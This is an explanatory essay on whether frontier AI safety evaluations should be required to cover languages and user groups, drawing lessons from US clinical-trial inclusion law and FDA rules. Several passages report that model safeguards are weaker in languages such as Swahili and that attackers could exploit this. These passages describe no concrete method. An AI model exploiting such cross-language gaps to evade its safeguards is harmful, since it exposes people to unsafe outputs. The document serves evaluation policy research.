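# Should Frontier AI Evaluations Be Required to Cover Different Groups of Users?

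## What it means for an evaluation to cover a group

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, partly to find out whether a model will help with harmful requests. They run many of these tests only in English. If a model passes an English-only test, what can someone who will use it in Swahili conclude from the result?

A safety evaluation in English may provide very little evidence about how safe a model is in other languages. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into five other languages. An automated grader counted no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili. No native speaker checked the grader's labels, so eight is a rough figure. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two commercial models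 on prompts that test for stereotypes. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. This shows that the model behaves differently in the two languages, but not which users fare worse, because refusing is not always the better response. The paper concludes that readers should treat a claim of safety as a claim about English until someone shows that it holds for other languages.

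A test result holds for the people and conditions that the testers chose, but the people who later use the product may differ in language, age, health or education. In medicine, US law has required many federally funded trials to include women and minorities since 1993. This kind of rule is called a coverage requirement. It obliges whoever runs an evaluation to include named groups, report results for them, or both. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now have users in most of the world's languages, and the policy question is whether their developers should have a similar duty.

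### Trials and model evaluations

In a clinical trial, researchers recruit volunteers who fit set criteria, usually assign them at random to a treatment or a comparison such as a placebo, and compare the outcomes. A sponsor, typically a drug company or a public funder, pays for the trial. If the sponsor wants to sell the drug, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration examines the results first. Many results also appear in medical journals and public registries. The main result is an average over everyone enrolled. A drug can work well on average but help patients over 75 very little, so researchers also run subgroup analyses, which look within one group of patients or compare groups.

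To evaluate a frontier model, testers collect prompts, run them through the model and grade the answers by hand or with a second AI model. Patients and users usually take no part. A safety evaluation measures whether the model produces harmful output or behaves dangerously, and a capability evaluation measures how well it performs tasks. The developer does most of this testing itself and publishes the results at release in a document called a system card.

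Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is typical. The company ran most of the evaluations itself and used outside testers for some. In one safety test, it sent the model clearly harmful requests from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the programming interface with no extra instructions, and 99.53% of the time in the consumer app. A companion test used harmless requests on sensitive subjects to check for over-refusal, which means refusing requests that are fine to answer. Both tests used the same seven languages, which did not include Swahili.

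Governments run evaluations too, though on a smaller scale. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a joint exercise by public institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. The institutes tested two openly downloadable models in ten languages, including Swahili, and had human annotators review the answers in each. Vij, Chua and colleagues warn that safety in English may not carry over to other languages. They acknowledge that the exercise relied on one run per language and a small pool of annotators, and they present the scores as indicative.

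The word "include" means something different in a model evaluation than in a drug trial. A woman who enrols in a drug trial contributes her own body's response to the drug. In a model evaluation, prompts stand in for the group, and nobody from the group has to take part. A developer could run its English prompts through translation software and truthfully report that it had tested in Swahili. Vij and colleagues regard translation as second best. They write that testers would ideally rewrite each prompt with the local culture in mind, since even an English personal name left in a translated prompt can weaken the test.

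### Four duties under one word

People use "coverage" for at least four different duties, and a rule could impose one of them without the rest.

The lightest form of coverage is inclusion, which requires only that the group appear somewhere in the evaluation. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks (shared test sets that developers use to compare models) and found 219 languages in them, but describes the coverage as wide but thin. Swahili is one of the most frequently tested languages, yet most of that testing concerns skills other than safety. For low-resource languages, those with little digital text to train or test on, the audit found practically no safety tests. So a group can be present in a developer's capability tests and missing from its safety tests. According to *GPT-5*,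 an article in the language-industry publication MultiLingual, OpenAI had professional translators put a standard knowledge test into 13 languages, including Swahili, for its GPT-5 model. Good results on that test would show that the model can answer exam questions in Swahili, but not how it handles a dangerous request in the language.

Reporting a group's results is a separate duty from testing the group. A developer may include a group and then publish only a combined figure, as Anthropic did with the 94.67% above. In the April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the same seven languages and published a rate for each, from 97.53% in Chinese to 98.06% in Hindi. Readers can see that the languages barely differ there, but they can't check this in the later card. However, for the April card, Anthropic ran its harder set of harmful requests only in English.

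Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests in four languages and counts the safe answers. The combined figure could hide large differences between the languages.

| Language | Requests | Safe answers | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 700 | 679 | 97% |
| French | 150 | 144 | 96% |
| Hindi | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| Swahili | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The model's overall rate of safe answers is 95%, but it fails on three in ten Swahili requests. Swahili accounts for 5% of the requests and 30% of the unsafe answers (15 of 50). The developer could raise the overall rate to 97.1% by making every English answer safe, without improving the Swahili answers at all. Giving the four languages equal weight produces an average of about 89%, which is low enough to worry a careful reader but does not identify the language at fault. With more languages, a poor result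 in one of them lowers the average less. Anthropic reports an average accuracy of 94.0% for Fable 5.1 on a knowledge test in 42 languages. The average would be the same whether all 42 languages scored 94.0% or 41 scored 94.6% and one scored 70%.

Covering a group also means collecting enough data to detect a difference if one exists. A developer could include a group and report its results, yet still publish a very imprecise number. With only 50 requests, for example, a model that gives 35 safe answers might have a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 81%. This is the usual 95% confidence interval, a range built to capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Gaikwad's experiment has the same problem. On the 25 requests that came with a passage of supporting context, Llama gave unsafe answers to 24% in Swahili, but the interval runs from 11.5% to 43.4%, too wide to treat 24%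 as a reliable estimate for Swahili. Gaikwad instead bases the argument on all five non-English languages together, which had 35 unsafe answers out of 375, compared with none out of 75 in English. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap. The experiment therefore had enough data to show that English differs from the other languages as a set, but too little to say how large the difference is for any one of them.

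The most demanding duty is a performance floor, a minimum result that the model must reach for every covered group. If the floor is 90% for each language, the invented model fails, whatever its average. Inclusion, reporting and adequate data produce information, but a developer who complies with them may still release the model unchanged. A floor can force the developer to improve the model or withhold it. A floor also depends on the other duties, because nobody can enforce a minimum for a group that the developer never tested or tested with only a few prompts.

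Setting the floor is also difficult because the right standard may differ between groups. Age is the clearest case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for users under 18 in six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI grades the answers against stricter rules than it applies to adults. For example, romantic roleplay is off limits with a user whom the system classifies as a minor. A single rule would be wrong for at least one age group, so "the same floor for everyone" has to mean an equally suitable standard, not always an identical one.

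### Two reasons to cover a group

One reason for coverage is concern for the group's own members, who may get worse answers than other users or weaker protection from harmful ones. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers and advocates at civil-society organisations, takes this point of view. Its example is tuberculosis, which is common in India and has become much rarer in parts of the West. A developer who translates an English health test into an Indian language may never test the model on what Indian patients want to know about TB symptoms and care. The model could then pass, and the people who depend on it would discover its gaps only later. The same concern underlies coverage rules in medicine, and it would apply even if every user were honest.

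The other reason is misuse. If a model's safeguards are weaker in one language, anyone may be able to exploit the weakness, including people with no connection to the language, and the victims could live anywhere. This concern recurs throughout *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The brief also notes that some technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English, so a developer who tests only in English may underestimate how much dangerous help the model can give.

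The precedent of drug trials supports covering a group in AI evaluations to protect its members. It is not a close parallel for this second reason, misuse, because a drug that works badly in one group of patients does not become more dangerous to everyone else as a result. The case about misuse therefore needs its own evidence.

The purpose of an evaluation affects which languages it should cover and what should be published. Someone who cares about the group's members would choose languages by how many people use the model in them, and would test everyday matters like health questions. Someone who cares about misuse would choose languages by how weak the safeguards are likely to be, and might include one with hardly any users. The Frontier Model Forum recommends covering more languages in tests of deliberate attacks than in other tests, because an attacker can use any language, however rarely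 ordinary users speak it. Speakers of a language have an interest in seeing its results in detail. For weapons-related tests, however, the Forum wants developers to disclose methods and aggregate results but keep sensitive test items private, since those items could help an attacker.

### The question and the main positions

The question is whether the law should require developers of frontier models to test safety and capability across languages, cultures and kinds of user, and if so, which of the four duties it should impose. There are four main positions, some of which can be combined.

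The first option is to require coverage. A legislature or regulator would name the groups, or a method for choosing them, and a developer could not lawfully release a model without the tests. Gaikwad makes a similar proposal, modeled on the history of drug trials, that coverage should be a standing requirement for releasing a safety benchmark and that evaluation outside the West should have a permanent budget. That proposal applies to benchmark makers, while a coverage requirement for frontier models would apply to their developers. Supporters could still disagree about whether to require only inclusion and reporting or also set a floor.

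A more modest proposal is to require only disclosure. Developers would decide which groups to test but would have to publish the list, with separate results for each group. Buyers, journalists and regulators could then see, for example, that a model had not been tested for safety in Swahili, and draw their own conclusions. Bhatia and colleagues want developers to publish detailed results periodically, but they go beyond disclosure by also asking for testing by evaluators independent of the companies. Gaikwad applies a version of the idea to benchmarks, whose makers would declare the languages, jurisdictions and settings they leave out.

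Others would focus testing on groups for which there is some reason to expect a different result. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and no developer can test all of them in depth. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests tiers, with full testing for a set of high-priority languages, basic testing for some more, and a minimum safety floor plus research funding for low-resource languages. Its criteria for the top tier include the number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, and the variety of scripts and language families. The Forum offers this as guidance to developers, but a regulator could make the same scheme binding.

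The last position is to leave coverage voluntary, roughly as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments do. The Indian government announced them at its AI summit in February 2026, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as voluntary agreements. One concerns multilingual evaluation and, as Uppadhyay and colleagues quote it, aims for AI systems to work "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". Under this approach, each developer decides which groups to test, how thoroughly, and what to publish. A developer that falls short of the pledge may face criticism from the public and its customers, but no legal penalty.

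## The 1993 US law on women and minorities in federally funded trials

In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of US medical research, began urging researchers to include women in their studies. Congress's auditors reported in 1990 that NIH had made little progress, and in 1993 Congress made inclusion a legal requirement. NIH-funded research now enrols more women than men. However, a survey of trials published in 2015 found that only about a quarter of those open to both sexes reported or adjusted any outcome by sex.

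### From exclusion to a mandate

In the 1960s and 1970s the US government was more concerned with protecting women from drug trials than with including them. Reports came from Europe and Canada in the early 1960s that thalidomide, a sedative, caused fetal deaths and birth defects when taken during pregnancy. To protect any child a participant might conceive, a 1977 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guideline barred women of childbearing potential from the earliest drug trials (phase 1 and the first part of phase 2) unless the drug was for a life-threatening condition. According to the National Academies' *Improving Representation in Clinical Trials and Research* (2022), the ban applied even to women who were single, used contraception or had husbands with vasectomies.

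Many researchers also preferred men because they thought of a healthy young or middle-aged man as the normal research subject and worried that women's changing hormone levels would confuse the results. The guideline left later, larger trials open to women. But *Twenty years and still counting* (Mazure and Jones, 2015), a history of these policies, recounts that when the FDA revised the guideline in 1993, it acknowledged that the guideline may have reduced women's participation in drug studies generally.

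A government task force concluded in 1985 that the shortage of women in trials had led to worse care for women, and NIH adopted its inclusion policy the next year. NIH asked but did not require grant applicants to consider including women, give a clear reason if they left women out, and look for sex differences in their results.

Nadel (1990), an official at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the outcome in testimony titled *Problems in Implementing Policy on Women in Study Populations*. NIH had taken almost three years to give its staff detailed instructions, and the booklet that most applicants used did not mention the policy. GAO read about 50 recent applications, most of them for studies of conditions that affect both sexes. About a fifth gave no information on the participants' sex, and over a third promised to include both sexes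 without saying in what proportions. Many reviewers had instructions not to count the inclusion of women towards a proposal's scientific merit, although the merit score was the main factor in funding decisions. NIH had also done little to implement its request for analysis by sex. Nobody could tell whether more women were joining studies, because NIH kept no central data on participants.

One of Nadel's examples was an NIH study of 22,000 male doctors, begun in 1981, which found that taking an aspirin every other day reduced heart attacks in men. Officials told GAO that they had left women out because including them would have cost more. Doctors therefore did not know whether the same advice would help women, harm them or do nothing. An answer came in 2005, when researchers published a separate trial of nearly 40,000 women.

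### What the law requires

The NIH Revitalization Act became law on June 10, 1993. It requires the director of NIH to ensure that women take part in each clinical research project the agency conducts or supports, and that members of minority groups take part in such research. The wording is slightly stricter for women, but in its guidelines NIH expects every study to include both groups. The Act does not cover trials that drug companies pay for themselves, which fall under separate FDA rules.

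The Act also requires the director to ensure that researchers design and run clinical trials to allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects women or minority participants differently from others. Congress applied this duty to any clinical trial that includes these groups. NIH narrowed it to phase III trials because they are the closest to changing medical practice. These trials usually compare a treatment with an alternative in several hundred people or more. In a smaller trial, researchers have to include women but don't have to compare their results with men's.

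Under the current text of *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical research* in the U.S. Code, NIH may not accept cost as a reason for leaving a group out of a clinical trial. For other clinical research, such as a survey of patients, cost can be a reason only if data of comparable quality about the group are or will be available from another source. A similar clause for AI developers would stop them from dropping a language because translators and graders are expensive. But the US clause doesn't set a minimum group size, so a researcher may still be able to save money by enrolling too few women to learn much about them.

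The Act lets researchers leave out a group if taking part would be inappropriate for its members' health or for the purpose of the study, as with women in a trial for prostate cancer. The director of NIH can name further exceptions. NIH can also waive inclusion in a clinical trial if substantial data show that the treatment has much the same effect in the group as in everyone else. Under NIH's guidelines, an applicant who wants to leave out a group must give a "clear and compelling" reason.

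Trials use the same minority categories as the federal census and health statistics, and participants classify themselves. Sharing these categories lets researchers compare trial data with other federal data. However, the categories may be a poor guide to who will respond differently to a drug, and NIH itself calls them "social-political constructs".

### How many participants each group needs

The requirements for addressing group differences in a phase III trial depend on what earlier research shows. NIH's *Revision* (2025), the current version of the guidelines, distinguishes three situations. In each, a "significant" difference is one large enough to matter for patients or public health, whether or not it is statistically significant.

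| Earlier studies | What the new trial must do | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support a significant difference | Answer a separate main question for each group | Enough in each group to answer its question |
| Strongly support no significant difference | Nothing specific, though NIH encourages inclusion and analysis | No minimum for any group |
| Do neither | Include the groups and plan a valid analysis | "Sufficient and appropriate" numbers, but not enough to detect a difference reliably |

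The first situation in effect calls for two trials in one, because if a treatment works differently in two groups, a single average describes neither. In *Fair inclusion of pregnant women in clinical trials*, van der Graaf, van der Zande and colleagues (2018) point out that such an average would hold only for a population with the same mix of groups as the trial. They also warn that doctors learn little about whether a treatment is safe and effective in pregnancy from a trial of women that includes only a few who are pregnant.

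When the earlier evidence is inconclusive, NIH asks for a valid analysis but not for high statistical power, which is a good chance of detecting a real difference. It defines a valid analysis as an unbiased one, which gives the correct estimate of the difference between groups on average. Researchers must assign people from every group to the treatment or the comparison by a fair process such as randomisation, judge the outcomes without bias, and use sound statistics. A small trial can meet these requirements, but its estimate can still be far from the truth because chance has a large effect on small groups.

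Suppose a trial enrols 320 men and 80 women, and half of each sex receive the drug and half a placebo. The true recovery rate on the placebo is 40% for both sexes, and the drug raises it to 60% in men but only 50% in women. If researchers repeated the trial many times, their estimates of the benefit to women would average the true figure of 10 percentage points, so the analysis is valid. But with only 40 women on the drug and 40 on the placebo, a typical 95% confidence interval for that benefit would run from about -12 to +32 points. The trial would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting that the drug works less well in women than in men. Researchers would need about 3,000 participants, half of them women, to raise that chance to 80%, a common target.

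This helps explain why NIH doesn't always demand high power. The 400 participants are enough to show that the drug works overall, and few funders would pay for 3,000 just in case the sexes differ. Comparing several racial and ethnic groups too would take even more people. Unbiased estimates from small samples also have some value, because later researchers can combine them across trials if they are published.

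The rule can perpetuate ignorance. If earlier studies enrolled few women, they probably can't show whether women respond differently. Because that evidence is inconclusive, the next trial needs only modest numbers of women, and it will probably be inconclusive too. Congress seems to have noticed this problem, and in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 it told NIH to clarify when researchers should design studies to detect differences between groups, including where no earlier study had shown one. NIH's current guidelines still don't require high statistical power in those cases.

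A regulator could sort languages for AI testing by the same scheme. Gaikwad found that a small model gave unsafe answers in other languages but none in English, which would be a reason to expect a difference between languages, at least in similar models. Under NIH's logic, a developer would then need to test enough prompts in each language to draw a separate conclusion about that language.

### Enforcement through grants

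NIH enforces the law mainly by deciding whom to fund. The 1993 Act made compliance part of a proposal's scientific merit, which ended the practice that Nadel had criticised. Outside experts now rate each plan for including women and minorities as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and for a phase III trial they also assess the plan for analysing results by group. At NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an unacceptable plan affects the proposal's score and blocks the award until the applicant fixes it. Since January 2025, NIH reviewers have considered inclusion under "rigor and feasibility", a change meant to stress its importance to scientific merit.

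NIH has less power once a trial is under way. Researchers report their enrolment every year, and NIH staff check it against the plan. But according to the trade publication PharmaVoice, the health department's inspector general found that flagging a trial for low enrolment seldom improves the numbers much. NIH can extend the recruitment period or let researchers change the study design, but the trial may still fall short.

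For years NIH only encouraged researchers to publish results by group. The Cures Act made this compulsory for some trials, and NIH's *Amendment* (2017) put the change into effect for grants awarded from December 13, 2017. When researchers register a covered trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, they must list the outcomes they will report by sex and by race or ethnicity. This makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking subgroup result and present it as planned. Researchers generally have to post the results within a year of the trial's primary completion date. If they don't, NIH must take that into account "as appropriate" when it considers them for future grants.

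The posting rule covers fewer trials than the duty to analyse. It applies only to phase III trials that also fall under the general registration law, mostly trials of drugs, biological products and devices that the FDA regulates. Researchers in a large NIH trial of a diet or a talking therapy may therefore have to plan an analysis by group without having to post it.

The 1993 law imposes three of the four duties that a coverage requirement can include. It requires inclusion in nearly all NIH-funded clinical research and, since 2017, reporting for some large trials. It requires adequate data for each group only where earlier evidence points to a difference. It does not impose the fourth duty, a performance floor, so a trial complies even if it shows that the treatment does nothing for women.

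Governments would find this form of enforcement hard to copy for frontier AI because developers pay for most of their own evaluations. No funder can withhold a grant until the test plan covers enough languages, so a government would need other leverage, such as control over a model's release.

### More women in trials, few results by sex

Women are well represented in NIH-funded clinical research. GAO's *Better Oversight Needed to Help Ensure Continued Progress Including Women* (2015) reports that they made up 57% of participants in fiscal 2014, and 60% in phase III trials. NIH (2026) counted 11.0 million participants in fiscal 2025, of whom 57.8% were female, 35.3% male and the rest of unknown or unreported sex. Among participants at US sites, 33.6% identified as members of racial or ethnic minorities.

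A few large studies can distort such totals. Women's share of enrolment in NHLBI's phase III trials fell from about 81% in 2022 to 44.5% in 2024, mainly because one women-only trial with 49,331 participants ended in 2023. Without that trial, the 2022 share would have been 48.2%. Among women in all of the institute's studies, the minority share rose from 39.6% in 2022 to 58.9% in 2023, largely because of new blood-pressure studies in Nigeria and Uganda, whose participants mostly counted as "Black or African American". Among women enrolled in the United States, the 2023 share was 35.0%. Enrolment in the African studies is not evidence that minority patients in America are joining trials.

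Minorities' share of trial enrolment has sometimes fallen. The National Academies cite a comparison of patients in trials funded by the National Cancer Institute, another part of NIH. Patients who enrolled in 2000–2002 were 24% less likely to be Black than those who enrolled in 1996–1998, after adjustment for age, sex and type of cancer.

*The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Geller, Koch and colleagues, 2018) examined whether researchers analysed trial results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Of 782 randomised trials published in 14 leading US medical journals in 2015, it included the 142 that were the main report of an NIH-funded trial conducted in the United States. Thirty-five of these enrolled only one sex. In the other 107, the median share of women was 46%, although in 16 trials it was below 30%. Only 28 of the 107 trials (26%) reported any outcome by sex or adjusted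 for sex in the statistical analysis. Of all 142 trials, 19 (13%) analysed or reported outcomes by race or ethnicity.

Geller and colleagues compared these results with their earlier surveys, from 2004 and 2009, and found no statistically significant change in inclusion, analysis or reporting. A review article, *Sex-related differences in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy*, cites a survey of 56 federally funded trials published in 2009. Women made up 37% of participants, and 75% of the trials did not report an outcome by sex, include sex in the statistical model or explain the omission. Women's enrolment may therefore have risen somewhat by 2015, but the share of trials that did any of these things stayed at about a quarter.

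The 26% figure is generous because it includes trials that only adjusted for sex, which allows for differences in how men and women fare overall but doesn't test whether the treatment works differently in them. But the figure may also make compliance with NIH's rules look worse than it was. The survey covered randomised trials generally, while NIH requires analysis by sex only in phase III trials, so some of the trials may have broken no rule. Some researchers may also have compared the sexes, found no difference and left it out of the article. NIH encouraged them to publish such findings but did not require it, and all of these trials were published before the posting rule took effect. Even so, a doctor who read the articles would usually not have learned whether the treatment worked equally well in women and men.

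It is also unclear how much the law contributed to women's enrolment. *Sex Bias in Interventional Clinical Trials* found that NIH-funded trials came no closer than industry-funded trials to enrolling equal numbers of men and women, although the 1993 Act binds only NIH-funded trials. This comparison can't settle the question, because the FDA changed its own policies for industry during the same period and the Act doesn't require equal numbers.

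One likely reason for the gap between enrolment and analysis is that NIH tracked only enrolment. In 2000, GAO's *NIH Has Increased Its Efforts to Include Women in Research* credited the agency with significant progress on inclusion and a new system for tracking it. According to Mazure and Jones, the same audit found that researchers were still not routinely designing studies for analysis by sex. In 2015, GAO found that NIH staff had a checklist for monitoring enrolment but no set place to record whether a trial would analyse its results by sex. NIH therefore could not say what share of its trials would do so, and officials told the auditors they were unsure a summary would be useful.

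NIH accepted GAO's recommendations. It added questions about analysis to the staff checklist starting in fiscal 2016, and GAO confirmed that it published data on researchers' analysis plans in December 2021. NHLBI reports that all of its phase III trials in 2022–2024 had a plan for valid analysis by sex, race and ethnicity. These records cover only plans, so they don't show how many trials went on to publish the comparison.

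Editors at one medical journal told GAO that an analysis by sex can give a wrong answer if the researchers did not design the trial for it. If so, when a rule requires researchers to publish results for every group but does not require enough participants, some of the differences they report will not be real.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The inclusion requirement remains in force under the second Trump administration. In May 2025, NIH's *Reminder About Inclusion of Participants in Clinical Research* (2025) told applicants that the agency still followed the law and that they must continue to submit inclusion plans. Two months later, NIH revised its guidelines to comply with an executive order on sex and gender. The new version, in effect since August 16, 2025, replaces "sex/gender" with "sex" and lists Middle Eastern or North African people as a minority group, in line with new federal standards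 on race and ethnicity. For now, researchers must still report data in the categories the government set in 1997. NIH (2025) described the policy as "substantially unchanged".

NIH's public statistics still focus on enrolment. In its fiscal 2025 data, released in May 2026, the agency broke down participants by sex, race, ethnicity and age. It reported that 720,577 people had enrolled in phase III trials, but not how many of those trials had compared results between groups.

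## The FDA's demographic rules and the stalled Diversity Action Plans

The FDA regulates the trials that drug companies fund themselves. Unlike NIH, it can keep a new drug off the US market by withholding approval. For decades, its rules on sex, age and race mostly concerned data about whichever participants enrolled. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to also set enrolment goals for each group in a Diversity Action Plan. The requirement has never taken effect because it depends on guidance that the FDA has not finalised.

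### Rules about data

In 1993 the FDA reversed its 1977 guideline, which had kept most women who could become pregnant out of the earliest drug trials. *Clinical Research Representation* (Wicks and Javitt, 2025), a short history on a blog about FDA law, recounts that the new guideline encouraged companies to enrol women and called for analyses of safety and effectiveness by sex. The guideline also set conditions on contraception or abstinence for women in early trials. But FDA guidelines are generally recommendations, so a company that enrolled few women was not breaking the law.

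A binding regulation followed in 1998. According to the summary in FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024), a company that applies to sell a new drug must present its safety and effectiveness data by sex, age and race, and must identify any group that needs a different dose. During the trials, the company must also send the FDA yearly counts of participants by the same traits. The regulation doesn't set a minimum number of participants from any group. If a trial of 600 people includes 12 Black patients, the company can comply by tabulating the results of those 12, although they would reveal almost nothing about how well the drug works in Black patients generally.

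In 2012 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which required the FDA to examine how well trials included people of different sexes, ages, races and ethnicities, and whether results for those groups were available. This requirement did not oblige companies to do anything new. The FDA published its report in 2013 (Siddiqui and Livornese, *Under FDORA, FDA to Require Most Drug and Device Trials to Submit*, 2023).

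The Drug Trials Snapshots, which the FDA began in 2014, made some of this information easy for the public to find. For each novel drug it approves, the agency posts a summary of who took part in the pivotal trials, which supply the main evidence for approval, and of differences between groups in efficacy and safety. The summaries depend on the data the company collected, so readers can see from a Snapshot that a trial enrolled hardly any older patients, but the Snapshot can't supply the missing data.

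| Rule | Enrolment | Analysis | Presentation of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 guideline | Encouraged for women | Recommended by sex | Only as part of the analysis |
| 1998 regulation | Not required | Only to identify groups that need a different dose | Companies must give the FDA data by sex, age and race |
| 2012 law | Not required | One review, by the FDA | One public report, by the FDA |
| Snapshots, from 2014 | Not required | No new duty for companies | The FDA publishes a summary for each novel drug |
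| 2022 law, not yet in effect | Companies must set goals, with no set penalty for missing them | Not required | Companies send plans to the FDA, which publishes combined figures |

### What a Diversity Action Plan must contain

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) became law on December 29, 2022, as part of a government funding bill. It requires a Diversity Action Plan for every phase 3 trial of a new drug and, where appropriate, for other pivotal trials. It also covers medical device studies, although the FDA said it would not ask for plans for small exploratory ones. A drug company would have to submit its plan by the time it sends the FDA the trial's protocol, or detailed design.

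In each plan, the company sets its own enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age group, gives its reasons for them, and explains how it intends to meet them. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA advised companies to start from the demographic mix of Americans who have the disease. If 30% of US patients with a condition are Black, the usual enrolment goal for Black participants would be about 30%. Companies could use general census figures for a product that almost anyone might use, such as a preventive vaccine, or when nobody knows who has the disease.

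The FDA also recognised that a company may need to enrol more people from a group than the group's share of patients would suggest, if there is reason to think that the drug or device works differently in that group. One of the agency's examples is skin colour, which can affect how well certain devices perform.

The FDA may waive all or part of a plan if the number or kind of people who have the disease makes a waiver necessary, if following a plan would be impracticable, or if a public health emergency calls for speed. It said it would grant waivers only rarely. A company could not get one simply because nearly all patients with the disease belong to one group. It would still have to file a plan that explained this.

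Enforcement is much stricter for submitting a plan than for meeting its enrolment goals. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that failing to submit a required plan would be a prohibited act, with possible civil or criminal penalties. A company that submits a plan and then misses its goals faces no comparable penalty. Congress also did not give the FDA authority to order studies after approval when a trial falls short, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plans Required Under US Funding Bill*. Another law firm, Reed Smith, found it unclear how the agency would deal with missed goals.

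The FDA would still have had some informal leverage. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Waivers Will Be ‘Very Rare’* reports an agency official's warning that companies that did not follow their plans could face questions from an advisory committee of outside experts or have to commit to further research after approval. The agency also has older powers to require some studies of products already on sale. AgencyIQ's *How FDA is already requiring companies to study the safety and effectiveness* describes how it uses them to get data on more diverse populations. But doctors who prescribe a drug in its first years on the market would not have those results.

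FDORA would also require the FDA to report to Congress every year on whether trials met their goals and, if not, what reasons the companies gave. The report would combine the figures, so readers could not tell which trials had missed their goals. The FDA encouraged companies to post their goals online but did not plan to require it.

### How the requirement stalled

Under the U.S. Code's chapter on *Drugs and Devices*, FDORA applies only to trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans. Companies need the guidance first because the law tells them to submit plans in the form it specifies. They also need time to prepare, since they choose trial sites and design their recruitment well before the first patient enrols. But Congress set no date for the duty to begin if the FDA never published the final guidance. It only gave the FDA deadlines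 to publish a draft within a year and a final version within nine months of the end of public comments.

The FDA missed both deadlines. It published the draft in June 2024 instead of December 2023, which made the final version due by June 26, 2025. If the agency had met that second deadline, companies would have needed plans for trials that began enrolling after about December 23, 2025.

In January 2025, the month President Trump returned to office, the FDA took the draft off its website without notice or explanation. According to Wicks and Javitt, it also removed its 2020 final guidance on diversity in trials and a new draft on sex differences in device studies. A federal court in Washington issued a temporary restraining order on February 11, and the documents went back up with a disclaimer rejecting any "gender ideology" in them. By June 10, the draft on the plans and the 2020 guidance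 appeared to be gone again. The deadline passed later that month without a final version.

In December 2025, the FDA published a different document, the final guidance *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), which replaces the 2020 guidance that had "diversity" in its title. It still recommends that companies enrol people who resemble the drug's likely users in age, sex, race and ethnicity. It also covers other traits, including disability, where people live, very high or low weight, and damage to organs such as the liver or kidneys. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) that the guidance does not require Diversity Action Plans. The FDA issued it under a 2017 law on who may join trials, so it does not start FDORA's 180-day clock.

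Congress has not repealed the requirement for Diversity Action Plans. It amended the same section of the drug law in November 2025 and again in February 2026, but the text on the legal-reference site CustomsMobile, which includes both amendments, still contains the requirement and still makes its start date depend on final guidance. As of December 2026, so far as the public record shows, no company has to file a plan.

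A law on AI evaluations could stall in the same way if its requirements took effect only after a regulator had chosen the languages or the test format. Legislators could guard against this by writing into the law a start date and a default list of languages that would apply until the regulator chose a better one.

### Who takes part in company trials

Women made up an average of 51% of participants in the trials behind drugs approved from 2014 to 2019, according to *Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies*. But their share stayed at about 40% in trials of cancer drugs and of treatments for heart, blood, kidney and endocrine disorders.

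Representation by race and ethnicity is worse. In *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, Zaaijer and Groen (2025) used the Snapshots to study 341 phase 3 trials behind drugs approved from 2017 to 2023. They compared each trial's shares of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White participants with those groups' shares of the US population, and counted a group as adequately represented unless its share of the trial was lower by a statistically significant margin. Only 20 of the 341 trials (6%) adequately represented all four groups. Another 89 did so for three groups, 141 for two, 89 for one and 2 for none.

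Of the trials for drugs approved in 2023, 23% had adequate numbers of Black participants and 30% had adequate numbers of Hispanic participants, compared with 81% for Asian participants. Over the whole period, representation improved for Asian people and did not change significantly for White people. It declined for Black people after a peak in 2019, and it seems to have declined for Hispanic people too, although the evidence for a steady trend is weaker.

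The Snapshots were public throughout these years, yet representation did not improve for the two groups that most often fell short, which suggests that publishing the data is not enough. This evidence is imperfect, because some of the trials may have begun as early as 2009, before the Snapshots existed, and companies were also moving trials abroad. Publication does seem to have coincided with better reporting. Zaaijer and Groen found figures for all four groups in 85% of the trials. They contrast the high reporting rates for approved drugs with a rate of 43% in a study of ongoing trials, though ongoing trials may differ in other ways.

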